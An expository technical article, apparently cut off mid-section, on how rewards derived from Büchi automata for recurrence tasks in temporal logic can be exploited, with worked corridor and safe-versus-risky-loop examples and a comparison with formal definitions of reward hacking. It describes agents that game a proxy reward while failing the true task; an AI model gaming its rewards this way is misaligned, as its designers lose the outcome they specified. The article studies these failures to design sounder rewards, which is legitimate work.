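# Exploiting accepting loops in rewards for infinite-horizon temporal-logic tasks

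## Tasks that never end, and the automata that track them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many of its familiar tasks end, such as winning a game or getting out of a maze, but others go on indefinitely. For example, a patrol robot should visit room A and room B again and again for as long as it runs, and should never enter room C. A task that requires something to happen infinitely often is called a recurrence task.

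To train an agent on a task that never ends, researchers usually start with a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen. Software translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks the agent's behaviour step by step. The agent earns a reward whenever the automaton makes an accepting move, but the agent can collect many of these rewards without doing the task.

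### Decision processes, policies and returns

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's surroundings. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, u) of landing in state s′ after taking action u in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For use with logic, each step also has a label that lists the basic facts true of it. The label {a} might mean that the robot is now in room A, and the empty label might mean that nothing of interest happened.

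A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the whole history and may involve chance, but a positional policy always takes the same action in the same state. Fixing a positional policy leaves a Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state.

There are two common ways to score a policy by its rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, define both:

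- the discounted return is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1;
- the average reward is the expected reward per step in the long run.

Average reward and discounted return can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 on the first step and nothing afterwards, while another earns 1 on every tenth step forever. The average reward is 0 for the first policy and 0.1 for the second. But with γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 1 for the first policy and only about 0.59 for the second. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the second policy's return to about 9.6, which reverses the discounted ranking.

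### What G, F and GF mean

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes infinite sequences of labels. Its formulas combine basic facts such as a, b and c using "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬), along with operators for time. The two time operators that matter most here are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). G φ is true of a sequence if φ holds at every position, and F φ is true if φ holds at one or more positions. Simple recurrence tasks don't use the other operators, "next" and "until".

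Nesting the two operators gives GF a, "always eventually a". It means that at every position, however late, there is still an a to come, or equivalently that a occurs infinitely often. Reversing the operators gives FG a, which means that a holds at every step from some point on. A sequence that alternates between a and nothing therefore satisfies GF a but not FG a. GF a also doesn't limit the gap between one a and the next, so a sequence with an a at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies it, even though the share of steps with an a shrinks towards zero.

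Some formulas can be settled after finitely many steps. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the two basic cases: a monitor checking that a good state is eventually reached can stop at the first good state, and a monitor checking that a bad state never occurs can stop at the first bad one. No finite stretch of behaviour can settle GF a, because the whole sequence satisfies the formula if a holds at every later step and violates it if a never holds again. In runtime verification, the field that checks systems while they run, a formula is monitorable if every finite stretch has some finite continuation that settles whether the formula holds, according to the definition used in *Runtime Verification* (2026). GF a is not monitorable, as *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) notes.

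Kazemi and colleagues class GF a as a fairness property, meaning that adding or deleting a finite beginning never changes whether a sequence satisfies it. Adding "never enter room C" breaks this symmetry. The patrol task is the formula

GF a ∧ GF b ∧ G ¬c,

where ∧ means "and". A single c refutes it for good, but no finite patrol can ever confirm it.

### Büchi automata and accepting sets

An ordinary finite automaton reads a finite word and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. An infinite sequence has no last state, so a Büchi automaton uses a different test. It has finitely many states, begins in a starting state, and takes a transition for each label it reads. Certain transitions are accepting, and each passage through one is an accepting visit. A run is accepting if it makes infinitely many accepting visits. Some works mark states as accepting instead of transitions, and Esparza,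 Křetínský and colleagues (2017), in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, point out that simple translations exist in both directions.

For GF a one state is enough. It has a loop for every label, and the loops whose label contains a are accepting.

The patrol task has two things that must recur, and a generalised Büchi condition fits it more directly. Such a condition has several accepting sets F₁, …, Fₙ, each of them a group of transitions, and a run is accepting only if it goes through every one of the sets infinitely often. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this very formula as their example. Their automaton has two states, x₀ and x₁, and starts in x₀:

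| Label read in x₀ | Next state | Accepting set |
|---|---|---|
| neither a, b nor c | x₀ | none |
| a only | x₀ | F₁ |
| b only | x₀ | F₂ |
| a and b together | x₀ | F₁ and F₂ |
| anything containing c | x₁ | none |

Every label leads from x₁ back to x₁, and none of these loops is accepting. Being in x₁ thus means that the robot has entered room C at some time.

A run that alternates between a and b forever stays in x₀ and takes transitions from F₁ and F₂ in turn, so the automaton accepts it. A run that produces only a also stays in x₀ and takes an accepting transition at every step, but all of these transitions belong to F₁, so the automaton rejects it. The automaton also rejects a run that alternates between a and b for a thousand steps and then produces one c, because that run takes only finitely many accepting transitions.

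An automaton with a generalised condition can be converted into an equivalent one with a single accepting set. Oura and colleagues object that this conversion fixes the order in which the run must visit the original sets and makes rewards rarer, which slows learning.

### How much guessing an automaton may do

The automaton for the patrol task is deterministic, meaning that the current state and the label determine the next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. For instance, they cannot express FG a ∨ FG b ("from some point on always a, or from some point on always b"), which Esparza and colleagues use as their example.

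A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same label, and it accepts a sequence if at least one of the possible runs is accepting. Such automata can represent every LTL formula. For FG a, the automaton can stay in its starting state for any number of steps, then guess that the last interruption of a is over and jump to a second state, where it accepts if a holds at every step from then on.

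A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton allows such guesses only at the beginning. It has an initial part and a final part, with three rules:

- all accepting transitions lie inside the final part;
- the final part is deterministic;
- no transition leads from the final part back to the initial part.

In the version that Oura and colleagues use, the only nondeterminism is a jump, called an ε-transition, that goes from the initial part to the final part without reading a label. Recent work such as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still builds on this design. The automaton for the patrol task needs no jump, and both of its states belong to the final part.

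In a decision process, the natural choice is to have the agent resolve the automaton's guesses during the run. With unrestricted nondeterminism, this can fail badly. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, describe an automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's but has to guess each letter before it arrives. If a fair coin chooses the letters, the chance of k correct guesses in a row is 1/2ᵏ, so the agent succeeds with probability 0 at a task that every sequence satisfies. A limit-deterministic automaton doesn't require endless guessing. In a finite decision process, transitions are random, not adversarial, and the run eventually settles in a region it never leaves. The agent can wait until then and make its one jump when it is clear which labels can still occur. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025)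 caution in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* that not every limit-deterministic automaton has this property. But the usual translations from LTL produce automata that do, and these are called "good for MDPs".

The deterministic Rabin automaton is an alternative that requires no guessing. Its acceptance condition also lists transitions that a run must eventually stop taking. Sadigh and colleagues (2014) derived positive and negative rewards from that condition in the first attempt to learn LTL tasks without a model of the environment. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that those rewards may fail to lead to an optimal policy, so they used limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead.

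### Running the environment and the automaton together

A robot standing in room A cannot tell from the room alone whether it has been in room C. The product solves this by pairing the state of the environment with the state of the automaton. It is itself a Markov decision process, and it works as follows:

1. The run begins in the pair (s₀, q₀), made up of the two starting states.
2. In the pair (s, q) the agent takes an action u, and the environment moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, u), just as it would without the automaton.
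3. The automaton reads the label of that step and moves from q to q′, so the new pair is (s′, q′).
4. If the automaton's transition belongs to an accepting set, the product's transition belongs to it too.
5. Where the automaton allows a jump, the agent has an extra action that changes q and leaves s as it is.

As an example, a robot moves through a small building with an entrance and rooms A, B and C. The only action at the entrance leads to room A with probability 0.9 and to room C with probability 0.1. From C the robot can only go to A. Once in A or B, it can stay where it is or cross between them. Each step carries the label of the room where it ends.

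Four places and two automaton states make eight pairs, of which the robot can reach six: (entrance, x₀), (A, x₀), (B, x₀), (C, x₁), (A, x₁) and (B, x₁). Room A appears twice. In (A, x₀) the patrol can still succeed, but in (A, x₁) it no longer can, because the robot has already broken the rule about room C.

### Where a run ends up

Under a positional policy, each state of a finite process is either transient or part of a recurrent class. With probability 1, a run visits a transient state only finitely often. Once the run enters a recurrent class, it stays there forever and, with probability 1, visits every state in the class infinitely often. Whether the automaton accepts therefore depends only on which recurrent class the run enters, and the transient part of the run affects acceptance only by determining that class.

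Suppose the robot always crosses to the other room. The entrance and (C, x₁) are then transient. With probability 0.9, the run enters the recurrent class {(A, x₀), (B, x₀)}, where it alternates between transitions from F₁ and F₂, and the task succeeds. With probability 0.1, it ends up alternating between (A, x₁) and (B, x₁), where no transition is accepting. If the robot instead stays in room A whenever it gets there, the more likely recurrent class is (A, x₀) alone. The run then takes an accepting transition at every step, but always from the same one of the two sets, so it never satisfies the formula.

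Recurrent classes belong to one particular policy. The corresponding idea for the whole process is the end component, which is a set of states with a selection of actions in each, such that the selected actions never lead outside the set and allow the agent to get from any state in it to any other. Weinhuber and colleagues recall the theorem that, under any policy, the run eventually settles in some end component with probability 1. Once inside an end component, the agent can stay forever and take every selected action in every state infinitely often, again with probability 1.

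An accepting end component contains at least one transition from every accepting set. In the example, (A, x₀) and (B, x₀) with all their actions form one. The state (A, x₀) with only the action "stay" is also an end component, but it isn't accepting because it contains no transition from F₂.

Kazemi and colleagues state that with a single accepting set, there is always an optimal policy that is positional on the product. In the environment alone, the same policy may need memory, which the automaton's state supplies. With several accepting sets, a positional policy may not be optimal, since the pair (s, q) may not indicate which set to visit next. An agent can instead choose at random among all the actions included in an accepting end component. It then visits every accepting set infinitely often with probability 1, though possibly with long detours.

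### The true objective and the need for a reward

The true objective is the policy's satisfaction probability, which is the probability that its infinite run satisfies the formula. *PlatoLTL* (2026) writes this as an expected value, the mean score over the policy's infinite runs, where a run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. In the example, the best possible value is 0.9 because no policy can avoid the risk at the entrance.

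Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, proves that the highest satisfaction probability in the environment equals the highest probability of meeting the Büchi condition on the product. Together with the theorem on end components, this reduces a question about infinite behaviour to one about reaching a target. The agent must enter an accepting end component with the highest possible probability, then stay there and keep visiting the accepting sets. This is routine when the transition probabilities are known, because a graph search finds the components and linear programming finds the best way to reach them.

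A learning agent does not know the probabilities. It could estimate them first, but many popular methods do not. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, u), for each state s and action u, of the discounted return from taking u in s. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ · max Q(s′, u′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and the maximum runs over the actions u′ available there. This update needs a reward at every step. The score of 0 or 1 for satisfying the formula cannot serve as this reward, because it belongs to the whole infinite run and, for a recurrence task, no finite part of a run establishes that the score is 1.

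The designer therefore has to assign rewards to individual transitions of the product so that the policies with the highest return also have the highest satisfaction probability. An obvious candidate is a reward of 1 for every accepting visit and 0 for everything else.

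## What it means to exploit an accepting loop

If the automaton has a single accepting set, this reward seems to leave nothing to exploit. A robot that circles through an accepting state forever satisfies the formula and collects infinite total reward, while a run that fails the formula collects only a finite total.

Expected total reward cannot rank policies, however, because it is infinite both for a policy that succeeds with probability 0.1 and for one that succeeds with probability 0.9. Learning algorithms therefore maximise the discounted return or the average reward, which stay finite but depend on how soon or how often rewards arrive. GF a is satisfied however late or rarely a occurs, as long as it occurs infinitely often. Many tasks also have several accepting sets, and some designers add rewards for progress between accepting visits. For these reasons, a policy can score high and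 still have a low probability of satisfying the task.

### A definition

Let P(π) be the satisfaction probability of a policy π, and let J(π) be its score under the chosen reward, either discounted or average. The policy π exploits the reward if there is another policy π* such that:

- no policy has a higher satisfaction probability than π*;
- P(π) < P(π*); and
- J(π) ≥ J(π*).

The comparison is with the best achievable probability rather than 1, because some failures are unavoidable. The robot in the small building had a 0.1 chance of landing in room C whatever it did, so landing there does not count as exploitation.

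The worst exploits score at least as high as every policy with the best satisfaction probability, so even a perfect learner can end up with one. Other exploits outscore only slow or clumsy ways of doing the task, so they are mainly a risk for learners that don't find a highest-scoring policy.

To see where the extra score comes from, it helps to separate the runs that satisfy the formula from those that don't:

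J(π) = P(π) · W(π) + (1 − P(π)) · L(π).

W(π) is the mean score of the runs that satisfy the formula, and L(π) is the mean score of the runs that violate it. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) uses the same split in a proof about its own reward. If W were the same positive number for every policy and L were always 0, J would be proportional to P and no policy could exploit the reward. An exploit therefore requires either violating runs with nonzero scores or a mean score for satisfying runs that differs between policies.

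This can happen in four ways:

- A run keeps visiting one accepting set and neglects another. It violates the formula but earns rewards forever.
- A loop with frequent accepting visits and a risk of failure outscores a slower loop that is certain to succeed. Hahn and colleagues insist on the opposite ranking: an accepting transition every ten steps for certain is better than one at every step with a 0.5 chance of not accepting at all.
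- A run makes accepting visits on its way to a region where it fails. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with two chains of states, one of which has accepting transitions all the way along but leads to a region that is not accepting.
- A run collects progress rewards on a loop that never reaches an accepting state. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, give an automaton in which an agent can circle through states 1, 2 and 0 and collect infinite reward without ever reaching the accepting state 3.

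Neglected sets are the only form of exploitation that requires more than one accepting set. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* guards against neglected sets and progress loops by keeping separate records of the accepting sets and the intermediate states that the agent has yet to visit.

### Two rooms and a corridor

The neglected set is the easiest exploit to work out in full. A robot starts in a corridor and has to visit rooms A and B again and again. Room A is one step away, and room B is five, so the round trips take two and ten steps. The robot cannot wait or turn back halfway, so its only choice is which room to visit next.

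The step into room A has the label {a}, the step into room B has the label {b}, and all other steps have the empty label. This building has no room C, so the automaton for the patrol task never leaves its state x₀. The robot earns 1 for any transition in F₁ or F₂, so it earns 1 each time it enters either room.

| Policy | Rewards per cycle | Average reward | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
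| always A | 1 in 2 steps | 1/2 | 0 |
| always B | 1 in 10 steps | 1/10 | 0 |
| alternate | 2 in 12 steps | 1/6 | 1 |

The robot earns three times as much by always choosing A as by alternating, but of these three policies only alternating satisfies the formula. The formula requires visits to both rooms, whereas the score adds up the visits, so extra visits to A can make up for missing visits to B.

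Raising the discount factor does not help. A robot that always chooses A earns its rewards on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. One that alternates, starting with A, earns them on steps 1, 7, 13 and so on. The discounted returns are therefore

- always A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²);
- alternate: 1 + γ⁶ + γ¹² + … = 1/(1 − γ⁶).

Dividing the first return by the second gives 1 + γ² + γ⁴, which is greater than 1 for every positive γ and grows towards 3 as γ approaches 1.

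| γ | Always A | Alternate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 2.47 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 17.1 | 2.94 |
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 167.1 | 2.99 |

A higher discount factor can correct the ranking if the worse policy eventually stops receiving reward, because the better policy can then catch up. Here the failing policy never stops receiving reward. Oura and colleagues prove that under their own reward, a policy that does not satisfy the formula receives nothing once its run has entered a recurrent class. The simple reward for the corridor lacks this property, because the loop through room A is a recurrent class that yields a reward of 1/2 per step forever.

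Changing the size of the rewards does not help either. Suppose the robot earns 1 for entering A and w for entering B. The average reward is then 1/2 for always choosing A, w/10 for always choosing B and (1 + w)/12 for alternating. Alternating beats always choosing A only if w is more than 5 and beats always choosing B only if w is less than 5. At w = 5 all three earn 1/2. An alternating robot spends 2 of every 12 steps on the loop through A and 10 on the loop through B, so its average always lies between the averages of the two loops.

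There may be little warning during training. Suppose the robot chooses A with probability p each time it is in the corridor. An average trip then takes 2p + 10(1 − p) steps, so the average reward is 1/(10 − 8p). This is about 0.17 at p = 0.5, 0.36 at p = 0.9 and 0.48 at p = 0.99. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the robot visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. At p = 1, the average reward reaches its maximum of 0.5, but the satisfaction probability drops to 0. An agent that gradually improves its reward therefore keeps a satisfaction probability of 1 until it reaches p = 1.

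The same mistake can spoil the evaluation of a trained policy. In 120 steps, "always A" makes 60 accepting visits and alternating makes 20, so counting visits favours the policy that fails the task. Counting completed cycles through both rooms gives 0 for "always A" and 10 for alternating. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* reports completed cycles for its task with two recurring goals.

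Rewards can follow the same principle. In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019), the reward depends on an accepting frontier, a record of the accepting sets the agent still has to visit.

### A faulty reward or a faulty formula

The formula itself can also be too weak, so the agent may satisfy it in a way the designer did not want. For example, suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to respond to every request and writes G (request → F delivery), where → means "if … then". The robot can satisfy this formula with probability 1 by blocking the door so that nobody can make a request.

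This robot is not exploiting the reward, because its satisfaction probability is as high as possible. Even a reward that ranked all policies exactly by satisfaction probability would rank this one first. The designer has to change the formula, perhaps by adding that the door must stay clear.

Researchers in formal verification call this problem vacuity. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple sign of it. If no request ever occurs, the specification still holds when any other formula replaces the response. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), an efficient way to detect vacuity dates from 2001, and vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers.

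A similar problem arises in reactive synthesis, where software constructs a controller from a formula. The formula often has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees", and a controller can satisfy it by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions. Two remedies change what counts as success. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) presents a method that rules out such controllers, and *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a similar strict requirement that the system never prevent the environment from fulfilling its assumptions.

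The patrol formula also has a weakness, because GF b doesn't limit the time between visits to room B. If the building's owner wants someone to check the room every hour, the formula needs a deadline.

When a trained policy π behaves badly, comparing it with a policy π* that has the best satisfaction probability helps to locate the fault:

- if P(π) equals P(π*), the formula allows the bad behaviour and needs to be stronger;
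- if P(π) is lower and J(π) is at least as high as J(π*), the reward is at fault;
- if both P(π) and J(π) are lower, the reward ranks these two policies correctly, and the agent may simply not have learned enough.

General accounts of reward hacking don't usually make this distinction, because most tasks have no formula between the designer's intention and the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead separates flawed reward signals from environments with bugs or missing constraints, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The corridor example is a clear case of a flawed reward signal, since the robot exploits no bug in the environment.

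### Misleading proxies in the literature on reward gaming

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the reward used in training (the proxy) while doing badly on the true objective. In one of the best-known examples, which also involves a loop, a boat in a racing game spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track (cited in Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*).

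They propose the first formal definition. Two reward functions with scores J₁ and J₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates this for a proxy and a true reward: the proxy ranks a strictly worse policy strictly higher.

If J₁ is the satisfaction probability and J₂ is the discounted return, the definition covers the corridor. At γ = 0.99, "always A" has the higher return (50.3 against 17.1) but the lower satisfaction probability (0 against 1). The definition also covers the other three kinds of exploit whenever the exploiting policy scores strictly higher.

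Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability does not cover ties. If room B is also next door to the corridor, every policy earns a reward on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so every policy's return is 1/(1 − γ²). Skalse and colleagues point out that a constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other. Yet "always A" now ties for the highest return, and an agent may well settle on it. This is why the definition of an exploit uses "at least as high". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) has a looser criterion that includes such ties, because it counts a reward as misspecified whenever the reward fails to preserve the true objective's ordering.

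In their main theorem, Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stationary policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof relies on discounted return being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Satisfaction probability is not such a sum. In the corridor, it jumps from 1 to 0 as p reaches 1, while every discounted return changes smoothly. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to temporal-logic tasks, although the definition of unhackability does.

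The definition is also broad, since a single misranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable. Suppose the robot earns 1 only when it has entered both rooms since its last reward, and γ is 0.99. A robot that visits A and B once and then always chooses A earns about 0.94. Another robot makes 500 trips to A before it begins to alternate, and it earns less than 0.001 although it satisfies the formula. The reward is therefore hackable, but a robot that alternates from the start earns about 8.3, far more than either. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. They chose it because a learning agent may not find the best policy.

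*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that scores lower on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as the less strict of the two.

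If the base policy in the corridor is to toss a fair coin before each trip, optimising the reward lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. The correlation is harder to check, because the satisfaction probability is defined over whole runs and gives no true reward for a single step. The choice of base policy also matters. If the base policy satisfies a formula with probability 0.5 and the trained policy with probability 0.8, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result reward hacking. But the trained policy is still exploiting the reward if another policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and scores no higher.

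## Frequent visits against certain satisfaction

The corridor robot could neglect a room because its task had two accepting sets. Even with a single accepting set, a reward of 1 per accepting visit can rank a policy that often fails above one that always succeeds.

Suppose a loop takes n steps and contains one accepting visit. Its average reward is 1/n, and its discounted return, starting with a visit, is 1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ). Both shrink as n grows, so an agent maximizing either one prefers shorter loops. This is harmless if the agent can enter every loop safely, because any of them satisfies the formula. But if it must risk failure to reach a shorter loop, maximizing reward can make it less likely to satisfy the formula.

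### Rewards from Rabin automata

The earliest rewards for LTL tasks used deterministic Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ). A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) turns each pair into a separate reward function that is positive in Gᵢ, negative in Bᵢ and 0 elsewhere. The agent learns one policy per pair, and a graph search then identifies which of these policies satisfy the formula with probability 1. According to the paper's main theorem, at least one of them does so if any policy can, provided that γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

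Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with two counterexamples. In one, a robot on a two-by-two grid must satisfy the formula (FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b. One cell next to its starting cell has the label g₀, the other has g₁, and the diagonal cell has b. The action "go" moves the robot to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p, while "rest" leaves it in place. The robot is certain to satisfy the formula if it goes once and then keeps resting.

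But each reward function gives a reward at only one of the two goals, so a robot that lands on the other goal moves on and may enter the b cell. At p = 1/2, it reaches the rewarded goal at once with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it has a 1/2 chance of returning to the start and trying again. Its probability of success, x, therefore satisfies x = 1/2 + x/4, which gives 2/3 instead of 1.

In the other counterexample, the task is to reach green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue one, or GF green ∧ G ¬blue. A deterministic Büchi automaton can express this, so there is no set Bᵢ to penalise, and every accepting transition gives the same positive reward. In the starting cell, one action allows the robot to satisfy the formula with probability 1. A second action leads to one green cell with probability p and to another with probability 1 − p. When p exceeds 1/2, the policy with the highest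 average reward chooses the second action. This policy also has the highest discounted return when γ is large, but it does not satisfy the formula with probability 1.

### A safe loop and a risky loop

Voloshin and colleagues give a smaller example in which every number is easy to check. The agent chooses once, at the start, between two actions:

- Action A leads to a loop with an accepting visit every two steps.
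- Action B leads with probability α to a loop with an accepting visit at every step, and otherwise to a dead end with no accepting visits.

The satisfaction probability is 1 for A and α for B. If the first step already counts as an accepting visit when it enters a loop, the discounted returns are

- A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²);
- B: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ).

B has the higher return exactly when α > 1/(1 + γ), because 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ). A's average reward is 1/2 and B's is α, so B has the higher average reward when α > 1/2. The following table uses α = 0.6.

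| γ | Return of A | Return of B | B wins if α exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 6.00 | 0.526 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 60.0 | 0.503 |
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 600.0 | 0.500 |

At γ = 0.99, B therefore exploits the reward, and even a perfect learner would choose it. Runs that reach the dead end earn nothing, so L is 0. The exploit comes entirely from W, the mean score of satisfying runs, which is 50.3 for A and 100 for B.

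Voloshin and colleagues state that B wins at every discount factor once α exceeds 1/2. This is slightly too strong, as the first row of the table shows. At α = 0.6, A wins for any γ below 2/3, but at α = 0.9 it wins only for γ below 1/9. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) uses α = 0.99, where B wins for any γ above about 0.01. No positive γ gives the right ranking for every α below 1, and the agent does not know α in advance.

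A low γ also causes new errors. At γ = 0.6 and α = 0.6, A's return is only slightly higher, at 1.56 to 1.50. If the path to A's loop were five steps longer, A's return would fall to 0.12, although its satisfaction probability would still be 1.

The loss can be much larger when the loops differ more in length. If the safe loop takes n steps and the risky one takes m, B wins when

α > (1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γⁿ),

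and the right-hand side approaches m/n as γ approaches 1. With a safe loop of ten steps, a risky loop of one step and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.105. The agent would then give up certain success for a policy that fails almost nine times in ten.

A penalty for entering the dead end works only if it is large enough, and the size needed depends on the risk. With a penalty of C, B's return becomes α/(1 − γ) − (1 − α)C, so at γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 24 if α is 0.6 and about 397 if α is 0.9. The designer would need to know the risk, or else choose a huge penalty and hope that it is enough. The automaton also needs a failure state to which the penalty can be attached. For the task GF a, the automaton has only one state, and it stays there even when the agent has failed by getting locked in a room without an a.

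### Discounting only at accepting visits

Voloshin and colleagues propose not discounting for the time between visits. Under eventual discounting, a form of visit-based discounting, each accepting visit earns 1. The discount factor is γ for a step that leaves an accepting state and 1 for any other step. The first visit is therefore worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however many steps lie between them.

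A satisfying run makes infinitely many visits, so it always earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, the example becomes:

| Action | Satisfaction probability | Discounting by time | Eventual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50.3 | 100 |
| B | 0.6 | 60 | 60 |

A now scores higher for every γ between 0 and 1 and every α below 1. W is the same for all policies, so a fast loop can no longer make up for a lower chance of success. The score still includes visits that a run makes before it fails, and Voloshin and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. Hahn and colleagues' remedy, which ends the run with a small probability at each accepting visit, is also unaffected by the time between visits.

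Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a more general scheme with two discount factors, γ_B for accepting states and γ for all others:

| State | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| not accepting | 0 | γ |

Each reward is weighted by the product of the discount factors of all earlier states in the run. If γ were 1, a run with infinitely many visits would earn (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, and the value of a state would be close to a satisfaction probability. Eventual discounting is the case γ = 1, apart from the constant factor 1 − γ_B.

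Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ below 1. They prove that the value of every state tends to its satisfaction probability if γ, the discount factor between visits, and γ_B, the discount factor at visits, both approach 1, with γ doing so fast enough that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. A finite process has finitely many positional policies, so once γ exceeds some threshold, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Their argument for this threshold uses the smallest gap between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies, which a learner does not know.

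Their experiments use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, which makes the ratio 0.001. In a loop of n steps with one accepting state, the value of that state is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹). The true satisfaction probability is 1 for every row of this table:

| Steps in the loop | Value of the accepting state |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.911 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 |

These settings rank A above B, with values of about 0.999 and 0.6. But if A's loop took 1,000 steps, its value would be about 0.5, and B would rank higher again. The two factors therefore protect against risky short loops only if the safe loop is short compared with (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ), which is 1,000 steps here.

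In one experiment, a robot on a grid has to reach a safe cell and stay there without ever entering an unsafe one. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. From one corner, the shortest route to a safe cell has a 0.2 chance of taking the robot into an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes of Q-learning, the robot took a different route that reaches a safe cell with probability 1 and never enters an unsafe one.

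### Delays and ties

Setting the discount between visits to exactly 1 removes any incentive to be quick. Jackermeier and Abate illustrate this with the task F a, where every policy that eventually reaches an a earns the same return, however many steps it takes. They discount every time step because, they argue, people in practice often prefer a faster policy even if its satisfaction probability is slightly lower. However, their objective does not ensure that the loss in probability is slight. With loops of one and ten steps, it can be almost 90 percentage points, as calculated above.

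Waiting forever is worse than being slow. Suppose a robot stands next to an accepting loop and can either wait or enter it. If certain success is worth 1, entering has value 1, and so does waiting one step and then entering. The estimates for "wait" and "enter" are therefore equal, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate may wait at every step. Its satisfaction probability is then 0, even though both estimates are correct.

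Hahn and colleagues describe the same tie for their own method, in a process with one state, an accepting loop and a non-accepting loop. Their software handles the tie by choosing uniformly at random among all actions with the highest estimate, so the agent takes the accepting loop infinitely often with probability 1. A discount factor slightly below 1 also breaks the tie, since each step of waiting then reduces the value. With γ = 0.99999, the reduction is only a hundred-thousandth of the value, which ordinary errors in learned estimates can easily hide.

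### When the Bellman equation has several solutions

There is a further difficulty with learning the values in the first place. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it. Under the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, for a fixed policy, it reads

- V(s) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · (expected value of the next state), if s is accepting;
- V(s) = γ · (expected value of the next state), if it is not.

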